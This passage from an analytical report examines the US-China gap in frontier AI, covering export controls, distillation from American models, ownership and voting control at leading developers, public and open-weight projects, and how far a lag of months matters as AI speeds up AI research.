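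This result may not extend to language models. Police forces have more video of faces than any private company could collect, but they have no comparable advantage in the text and code that language models learn from. Government data might still help with specialized models for hospitals or courts.

Public contracts are also small relative to the cost of frontier AI. Chinese governments spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020, according to a ChinaFile investigation that *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* cites. That is about a sixth of what Anthropic raised in one funding round in September 2025.

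The measure of success is different too. Beraja and colleagues counted new products, which they describe as generally small inventions that do not shift the frontier much. A language-model developer needs one very good model, and producing 50% more models would not necessarily bring it closer to the frontier. The study shows that political repression can be compatible with innovation, and in one industry can even promote it, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek or Moonshot succeeded.

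### How the gap changed in 2026

When export controls began in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead. By July 22, 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, but Bloomberg Intelligence also found that the gap had narrowed. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, it had put the gap at 10 to 15 percent on average over the previous 12 months. It lowered its estimate after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking of models that write software on their own, and lowered it again in September because of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

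The outlook for Chinese AI became more pessimistic in late November. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to compute abroad. A day later, Ahmed warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

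The jump in estimates from weeks to nine months exaggerates how much the lag grew, because the estimates use different tests and the nine-month figure was a warning about the future. Epoch AI had already put Kimi K3 about five months behind at its launch in July, when others estimated weeks. Still, slower releases would increase the lag even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as before. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each five months behind the frontier at launch, its lag would grow to 11 months just before the next release and average eight. With a year between releases, the lag would reach 17 months and average 11.

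Having many developers reduces this problem. If four equally good companies each released a model once a year, evenly spaced, China would get a new one every three months and its average lag would be only six and a half months. This works only if the companies do not all slow down for the same reason. But in November, two of the leading companies both faced scarce chips and tighter limits on copying from American models.

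### Export controls on chips

Chinese developers partly avoided American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that such chips were decisive for developing Kimi K3. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires an export license to supply chips to a foreign data center that would give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would take 750 of these chips about two and a half years, even if each completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

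The effect on Moonshot was quick. According to the Taiwanese site yam News, the company canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It was renting more compute in Europe and planned to discuss training on Chinese chips. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

But the November rule can't have caused the lag that existed when it took effect. It also doesn't explain why Zhipu was already behind schedule, though earlier controls may have contributed. Li (2026) reports in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* that new financing had eased Zhipu's shortage of compute by September, which suggests that the shortage was partly financial.

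Chinese policy has also made chips scarcer. In September 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The policy is meant to build up domestic suppliers, which have made some progress. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. But the former head of a Chinese government research academy told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

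### Copying from American models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an early case. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. Distillation lets a developer short of compute pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it in training.

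Anthropic said in September that it suspected nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models were part of distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, among others. If each exchange contained 1,000 word fragments, that would be 200 billion fragments, or 2 percent of the ten trillion that a large model might use in the first stage of training. Distillation on this scale can't replace that stage, but it could be very valuable later in training, since DeepSeek improved its smaller models with only about 800,000 examples.

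Sources disagree about how much of China's progress came from copying. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as well. Both sides have a stake in the answer. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited its own changes to the model's design.

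The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is some evidence that copying matters. One of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. If Zhipu had not relied on answers from American models, blocking them should have made little difference. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot looked for other sources after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. But these reports rely on anonymous sources and concern only two companies.

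Hayek's remark about borrowing therefore applies at least partly to China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities built with Chinese compute, talent and data from those derived from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. They suggest asking how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China would soon catch up and might move ahead if most of its progress is homegrown, but it would slow down too if most of that progress depends on American models.

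### How much is due to institutions

Export controls make China's lag longer than its institutions alone would, and distillation makes it shorter. Nobody has measured either effect well, so we can't tell whether China would be closer to the frontier or further from it without them.

Some evidence suggests that limited access to chips explains more of China's lag than political control does. Leading Chinese developers describe compute as a central constraint, while French developers can buy Nvidia's best chips freely and are further behind. The comparison with France is imperfect because China has a much larger economy and far more AI engineers. Political control may also do harm that takes longer to appear. The computer scientist Tang Jie told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own, not just improvements to existing approaches. The shortage of breakthroughs could result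 from censorship and central control, or simply from China's position as a follower.

Authoritarian government is not enough to bring a country to the frontier. Russia has no developer near the frontier, and neither does the United Arab Emirates, despite its wealth and its ability to build data centers quickly. China also has a huge home market, strong universities, and many private companies with technical staff and money to spend.

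### What China has in common with the United States

China is good evidence that a country can come within months of the frontier without competitive elections, independent courts or free speech. It is weaker evidence about whether such a country can lead, because no authoritarian country has yet built the world's best general-purpose model.

China also counts against part of the claim about markets. The Chinese state owns banks, directs investment and can stop a company's listing at short notice, so markets there are not lightly constrained in the usual sense. A defender of the claim could answer that AI developers there still compete intensely, and that the state has mostly let them choose their own research.

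We can learn little from China about societies that spread ownership or workers' bargaining power widely. In both China and the United States, founders, managers and private investors control most of the leading AI developers, and unions have almost no influence over them. If frontier AI required concentrated ownership and weak labor, we would expect these two countries to be ahead. The European Union, whose economy is about as large as China's and whose workers have much more power, is further behind.

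That pattern fits the claim but doesn't establish it. China and the United States also have large unified markets, giant internet companies and a great deal of compute, any of which could explain why they are ahead of Europe. A democracy with dispersed ownership and China's other advantages might do as well or better, but no such country exists to compare with China.

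## Who owns the AI developers and whether it matters

The leading American and Chinese developers have similar kinds of owners. That doesn't tell us whether a frontier project needs such owners, because an AI company can be concentrated in several ways:

- *compute*, when one project can use a huge number of chips at once;
- *money*, when one organization can spend billions on something that may fail;
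- *legal ownership*, when a few people hold most of the claim on profits;
- *voting control*, when a few people choose the directors.

### What a frontier project needs

A frontier project needs concentrated compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, though it calls the second figure speculative. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Grok 4 would have needed 139 million chip-hours, which would cost about $280 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Chips often achieve less than half that speed, so the real cost was probably higher.

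A developer spends only a small part of its money on the final training run. It also pays for experiments, failed runs, staff, and the computers that serve its customers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in the IPO papers Anthropic filed in October. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30. Few organizations can make commitments of that size, so a frontier project needs concentrated money too.

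It is much less clear that frontier AI development needs concentrated ownership or votes. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon. Each share in either company carries one vote. Both have spent enormous sums on data centers and on stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies with dispersed shareholders can supply the money and the compute. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon has built a leading model of its own, and a small group controls the votes at all five developers discussed next.

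### Who controls five American developers

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) describes five classes of stock in the company's October filing. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Members of the public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9 percent. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

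The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 9 percent of the company. If they give away 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, they will be entitled to less than 2 percent of the profits but will still hold 50.1 percent of the vote.

That vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives its members no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner, but their shares have no general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them.

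OpenAI's founders have no comparable voting rights. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that a nonprofit foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. In October 2025 the foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly took no shares in the restructured company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But the foundation is not very independent of the company, since most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

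Legal power over OpenAI has also proved hard to use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the votes to dismiss him, but the staff could have taken their knowledge, the company's most valuable asset, to a competitor.

Google, Meta and SpaceX have more conventional founder control. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have 52.7 percent of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of Meta's votes and about 13 percent of the economic interest, according to *Pre-Declaration* (2026) by the British pension manager Railpen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. Before the merger, Musk held about 40 percent of SpaceX's equity and nearly 80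 percent of its votes.

The last column uses the Artificial Analysis ranking for early December 2026:

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Economic stake of those in control | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust (four seats), founders (three) | Trust none, founders about 9% | First |
| OpenAI | Foundation | 26% in October 2025 | Second |
| Google | Page and Brin | Ten-vote shares are 6.9% of all shares | In the top ten |
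| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 13% | Outside the top ten |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 40% before the merger | Outside the top ten |

### Does founder control go with better models?

In this table, companies under tighter founder control tend to have worse models. Musk and Zuckerberg have the most control over their companies and the lowest-ranked models. The two best models come from the companies whose founders can't choose a majority of the board.

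Five companies are too few to show that this is more than luck. They can be ranked by quality in 120 orders, and the actual ranking is the reverse of their order by founder control, except that Anthropic and OpenAI are swapped. If control had no effect, a match or reversal at least that close would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. One good model from Meta would also change the ranking.

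Each company's own history is more informative, because its rank changed while its control stayed much the same. Google trailed OpenAI for most of 2023. In February 2026 its Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly had the highest score in Epoch AI's data, but OpenAI was ahead again two weeks later. Grok 4 was level with the best model when it appeared in July 2025. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, was only about two months behind. Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin were in control throughout. Founder-controlled companies can therefore be at the frontier or fall behind it.

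A company's success can also help its founders gain control. Anthropic's founders obtained their special share when the company went public, and by then it already had one of the best models. Investors who badly want to buy shares have little power to demand votes, but they might have insisted on them at a weaker company.

Founder control could still help in ways this comparison misses. The evidence from ordinary firms suggests it can protect long projects from impatient shareholders, and Zuckerberg can spend heavily on AI without worrying that shareholders will remove him. In May 2026 a proposal to give every Meta share one vote won about 26 percent support, according to Barchart. If Zuckerberg voted against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favor. We don't know what Meta would have built if those shareholders had won. They might have cut its AI spending, or replaced managers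 who were using the money badly.

### Where the money comes from

Customers pay a large part of the running costs. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Before going public, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Investors' money mostly lets it commit to data centers years before it can fill them.

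Much of that money comes from firms that invest other people's savings. Fidelity, Capital Group and Baillie Gifford, which manage mutual funds and pension money, took part in a funding round described in *Anthropic raises $65 billion, nears $1T valuation ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that The Philadelphia Inquirer said valued it at $852 billion. If the OpenAI foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26 percent stake would have shrunk to about 22 percent, but the foundation would still appoint every director.

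The public now also invests directly. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each in November, worth about $81 billion, and SpaceX had raised about $75 billion in June (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). OpenAI could probably have gone public too, but Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety and alignment (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026).

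Seven suppliers (Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC) together bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the public offering. Zinner shows that $12.5 billion of this, from Google and AMD, replaced financing they had already promised. Suppliers also get part of their money back when Anthropic buys chips and computing time. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. These rights could give a supplier influence without votes, although Zinner notes that they are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

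Even Alphabet, Google's parent, no longer relies entirely on its own profits. It expected to invest between $180 billion and $190 billion in 2026 and sold $10 billion of shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the Miami Herald reported. Alphabet offered another $16.75 billion of stock in two June prospectuses (Alphabet 2026). Together, the sale and the offerings equal about 14 percent of the year's planned investment.

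Berkshire paid $351.81 for each Class A share, which has one vote, and $348.20 for each Class C share, which has none. The difference of about 1 percent suggests that investors place little value on a vote in a company they can't control.

Developers can also borrow. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Insurers and pension funds buy such bonds for the interest and have no say in what Meta builds, unless it breaks the terms of the loan.

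A frontier developer can already combine fairly dispersed ownership with central management. Millions of savers own small pieces of these companies, directly or through funds, while a few people decide what the companies do. Ownership is dispersed only among people with savings, and the poorer half of American households own almost no shares. A public fund could buy stock on the same terms as Fidelity and hold it for every citizen. No one has tested whether investors would supply as much capital if citizens or employees also chose the directors.

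### Public and non-profit models

A few projects have tried to build large models outside this system. The comparisons with the frontier below are rough, because the projects used different tests:

| Project | Released | Parameters | Training operations | Lag at release |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 4 × 10²³ | More than 2 years |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | More than 2 years |
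| Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ | More than 2 years |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32 billion | 1 × 10²⁴ | About 1 year in mathematics, longer in general knowledge |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | More than 3 years |

Of these, BLOOM had the most democratic decision-making. More than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries worked on it in a temporary collaboration called BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. Volunteers in working groups chose the data, the design and the license. The French government provided computing time worth about €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer, where 384 chips ran for nearly four months.

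The finished model handled 46 human languages, but on a broad set of English tests at Stanford University it scored below the original GPT-3, which was two years older and had used slightly less compute.

BLOOM's biggest technical mistake was training on too little data for its size, about two word fragments per parameter. In late March 2022, 18 days after its training began, DeepMind published evidence that about 20 fragments per parameter gives the best result for a given amount of compute. The model DeepMind trained to demonstrate this was much better than BLOOM and used only about 1.5 times as much compute. The mistake had little to do with committees, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind itself had all recently made it with larger budgets.

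Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center built the language model Apertus. They trained it on 15 trillion word fragments in more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 chips and about six million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. Before its final stage of training, Apertus was about level with Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on general language tests. The finished version did much worse in mathematics and programming than privately developed models of similar size.

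The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the Olmo models. It estimated that the compute for its largest Olmo 3 model, 1,024 chips running for 56 days, cost about $2.75 million. The model did about as well in a high-school mathematics contest as OpenAI's o1 had a year earlier. It also came close to the performance of an Alibaba model of the same size that had trained on six times as much text. Part of this success depended on other developers' work, because the institute trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions generated by Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models.

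All three projects published their training data and code as well as their parameters, so they contribute more to other people's research than their scores suggest.

### Training over many sites

Another approach is to pool chips that belong to many owners. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips must exchange their results after every step. Suppose each site computes for 20 seconds in each step and then sends one byte for each of 10 billion parameters over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Sending takes 80 seconds, so the chips are idle for 80 of every 100 seconds.

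Google DeepMind published a solution in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average the changes. If they average every 100 steps, the chips in the example sit idle less than 4 percent of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

Prime Intellect, a venture-funded company in San Francisco, used this method to train INTELLECT-1. About 30 contributors provided up to 112 chips on three continents. The model was small and far from the frontier, but it showed that training across ordinary internet connections could work. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute, and anyone with suitable hardware could contribute to its training without approval. It roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. But Grok 4 had used about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B the year before.

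Larger models will be harder to train this way. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes of memory during ordinary training, the capacity of 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so every site that holds a full copy has to be a small data center. Consistent with this, Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, by further training one of Zhipu's open models on 512 chips in one cluster.

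Computing can also be dispersed without dispersing control. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, all run by the same managers. Contributors supplied chips to Prime Intellect, but the company chose the model and belongs to its investors.

### Too little money or bad governance

All these projects had tiny budgets by frontier standards. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia gave an Allen Institute program $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. Anthropic's commitments for a single year are about 2,300 times that yearly average.

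Budget doesn't explain everything. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, fewer than Apertus. Released two months after Apertus, it was about seven months behind the frontier rather than years. Neither figure includes earlier experiments, for which Moonshot may have used far more computation. Moonshot's model also uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each word fragment, which gets more capability from the same computation, and it had much more training in reasoning.

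Some of the difference comes from the Swiss universities' goals. They left out text from websites whose owners had opted out, including text collected before the opt-out, and gave about 40 percent of the training data to languages other than English. Both choices probably lowered the model's scores on programming and English tests. Public ownership did not require either choice, and a private company could have made both, so this part of the difference is not evidence that public bodies are incompetent.

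The Allen Institute, however, trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as much text as Alibaba used and got nearly the same result. Because a small board runs the institute, much as in a company, this is evidence that a non-profit can be efficient, but not evidence about broad participation.

Public projects seem to struggle with continuity. BigScience was set up to produce one model, and when the money ran out its members returned to their other jobs. Companies train a new model every few months, keep the people who learned from the last one, and use sales to pay for the next. A one-time grant of computing hours can produce a model, but it doesn't sustain an organization that could improve it. Universities also can't match the pay at companies like Meta, which reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million in 2025. Better governance could fix the lack of continuity, but competing on pay would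 also take more money.

Europe's planned public computing centers will test how much it helps to have more compute. The European Commission's original plan, from February 2025, was to raise €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies would provide much of the money and public bodies the rest. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, one such center could repeat Grok 4's training in about 58 days.

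A European AI gigafactory could support a frontier project only if that project had the whole center to itself. Public supercomputers normally divide their time among many applicants, which is fair to researchers and good for science but keeps each project small. If the gigafactories do the same, Europe will have larger computing centers but still no frontier project. Europe would also need a team able to use the machines and a way to fund more than one attempt.

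Citizens, employees or volunteers have never chosen the leadership of an AI project with a budget as large as a frontier developer's. Neither the failures of small projects nor the success of private companies is therefore enough to tell whether such governance would work at that scale.

### Why open weights are not shared ownership

Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than any of the public projects. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

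The four-month estimate may be slightly low. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The best open model in the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from April, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

Founders and private investors control the companies that make the best open models, most of them Chinese, so the short lag of open models behind closed ones is not evidence that dispersed ownership works. OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, while keeping its best models closed, and it had the same owners and directors in both cases.

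Someone who downloads an open model gets no share of the developer's profits and no vote on what it builds next. If Moonshot keeps its next model closed, people who downloaded its earlier ones can't object at a shareholder meeting. Not everyone can run an open model at home, either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs about eight high-end chips.

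Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders something more permanent than shares would. The developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can reduce shareholders' power by issuing new stock or changing its charter. Open weights therefore weaken the developer's control over the published model but not over future ones.

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a small part of Anthropic and its future profits, but shareholders can't inspect Claude's parameters or run a copy. Moonshot's users have almost the opposite rights, since they can run Kimi without owning any of Moonshot.

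## How much a lag of months matters

A hospital can do a lot of good with an AI model that is several months old, but a bank using the same model may be unable to defend itself against attackers who have a newer one. People who disagree about how much a short lag matters tend to disagree about which of these situations is typical.

### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise less by inventing technologies first than by spreading them through their economies. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every industry. These technologies take decades to raise productivity because companies need new machines, skills and ways of organizing work, and in that time another country can overtake the inventor. Thomas Edison opened his first New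 York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not transform American factories until the 1920s.

The usual alternative explanation is that a rising power dominates a few fast-growing industries and profits from them before others catch up. Ding tests the two explanations by tracing events in three periods and asking whether the gains came early or late, in a few industries or many, and from inventing the technology or using it.

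| Period | Famous new industries | What spread widely | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles, steam engines | Iron machinery, in Britain | Britain took the economic lead |
| 1870–1914 | Chemicals, electrical goods | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, in the United States | The United States overtook Britain |
| 1960–2000 | Chips, consumer electronics | Computers, in the United States | Japan did not overtake the United States |

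Germany dominated synthetic dyes before 1914, and Japan made about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s, but neither became the leading economy. Ding thinks the countries that did lead had education systems that trained many ordinary engineers, and that this mattered more than having the best scientists. He also compared countries statistically and found that those with more training in software engineering tended to computerize faster.

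In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said he was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise. He asks how technology drove that rise, if it did. He also has only three cases, and general-purpose technologies are easier to identify in hindsight. The winners were Britain and the United States, so Ding's cases don't show that societies with strong unions or dispersed ownership spread technology faster. But training many engineers doesn't require concentrated ownership.

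Suppose the leader needs 20 years to put a new technology into full use, at a steady pace. A follower gets it seven months later but needs 15 years. The follower will be using it more widely than the leader two years and four months after the leader starts. If the leader needs two years and the follower needs 1.5, with the same seven-month lag, the follower never gets ahead, because the leader finishes first. Ding's argument is therefore weaker for a technology that spreads very fast. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's claim that AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology.

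### Why a short lag might compound

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI could permanently lose economic and political influence. Leicht assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers capture most of the profits, and that AI comes to dominate economic and strategic competition.

Under those assumptions, a lag of two months could do lasting damage. In cyberattacks, financial trading and some large-scale services, one side's AI competes directly with another's, so no fixed level of capability is good enough. Companies with the best models could also make the easiest discoveries first and lower their production costs before foreign rivals can.

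Some of these losses would recur without compounding. If American companies always found security flaws two months before everyone else, other countries would be exposed for two months each time, but the exposure would not grow. A lead compounds only if it makes the next lead larger. Leicht lists three ways this can happen: capable models help build better ones, revenue pays for more compute, and users generate data that attracts more users.

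Leicht worries most about how governments might respond. A country that keeps out American AI to protect a domestic developer makes its other companies use a worse product, and those companies then need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, which Leicht doesn't expect of aging rich countries. Leicht accepts that a protected economy could still grow in absolute terms while becoming less important.

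Leicht and Ding both want countries to use advanced technology widely, but they differ more over access to it. The follower countries Ding describes could usually get the technology, even when the leader tried to stop them. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but craftsmen left anyway and smugglers took machines abroad. An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withhold than craftsmen or machines were.

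### From months to task length

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours. If a follower moves along the same curve $T$ months later, the tasks it can do are shorter by a factor of

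$$2^{T/3.6}$$

| Lag | Tasks are shorter by a factor of | Follower's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |

The assumption that followers move along the same curve is a strong one. Estimates of China's lag come mostly from broad indexes, and a follower could be further behind on long software tasks than on short questions. The result also depends on how fast the time horizon grows. In an earlier version of METR's trend, it doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a seven-month lag means the leader's time horizon is 3.4 times the follower's.

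The ratios are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so a seven-month lag still corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 to 4.5. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. The ratio between the two countries' models would stay the same if the error affected both equally. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

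The calculation applies best to work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Where progress is slower, a lag of seven months means a smaller difference in capability.

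A model that handles tasks a quarter as long is worth more than a quarter as much. Suppose 85 percent of the useful work in an office comes in pieces shorter than 27 hours, and 70 percent in pieces shorter than seven. The follower's model could then attempt 82 percent as much work as the leader's. Employees could also split some of the longer tasks into parts short enough for the follower's model.

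### AI that speeds up AI research

A lag widens if the leader improves faster than its followers. The best evidence that this could happen is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

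The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the test results, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Still, Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already reached the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

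A follower's lag in months can stay the same for several months while the gap in capability widens. Suppose the leader and a follower each gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as the frontier recently has, and the follower is five months behind, or about 6 points. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower does not, the gap doubles to nearly 12 points after five months. The lag is still five months at that point, because the follower has just reached the level the leader had when it sped up. The lag then grows to 8.5 months one year after the speedup and 14.5 months after two years.

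If the follower doubled its pace too, the gap would stay at 6 points and the lag would eventually shrink to two and a half months. So AI-driven research widens the lag only if followers can't do it equally well.

Public evidence from 2026 shows no clear divergence so far. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of China's performance gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. Anthropic was already accelerating by then, but public models may show the change late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

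It is also uncertain how long the acceleration will last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research, more research effort produces more progress, and progress produces better models. A doubling of speed is evidence that a shortage of compute has not yet made extra research labor useless. But compute could become a bottleneck later, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

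### Withheld models and scarce chips

Anthropic gave only selected American organizations access to Mythos in April 2026. Leicht reports that the US government objected when Anthropic wanted to add others, because of security and limited compute. By late May, a small group of American companies had a two-month head start. At the pace METR measures, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.5 in two months. OpenAI also restricted the release of a cybersecurity model, and an executive order now gives the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before the public.

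According to Lawfare (2026), the government issued an export control order on June 12 that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and access returned on July 1. Even a short interruption shows a foreign company that it could lose a model its business depends on.

Such delays would produce a widening gap only if they became longer, or if developers used the withheld models to speed up their own research. A two-month delay would also leave a country that buys its AI much closer to the frontier than the best French model, which trailed it by 16 months.

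Access to chips could matter more over several years. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply that the compute used for the largest training runs roughly quadrupled each year between 2023 and 2025. A developer with a fixed number of chips would fall behind in compute by that factor each year, although better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Chinese companies have relied on such efficiency, which Bloomberg Intelligence thinks may sacrifice some performance. Ahmed names export controls among the reasons China's lag may reach nine months. If AI systems take over more research, a shortage of chips would limit research as well as training, since the automated researchers also need chips.

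### What keeps followers close

In the growth model of Acemoglu and colleagues, those who lag catch up through published research, but AI developers now disclose less. For example, METR's assessment omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

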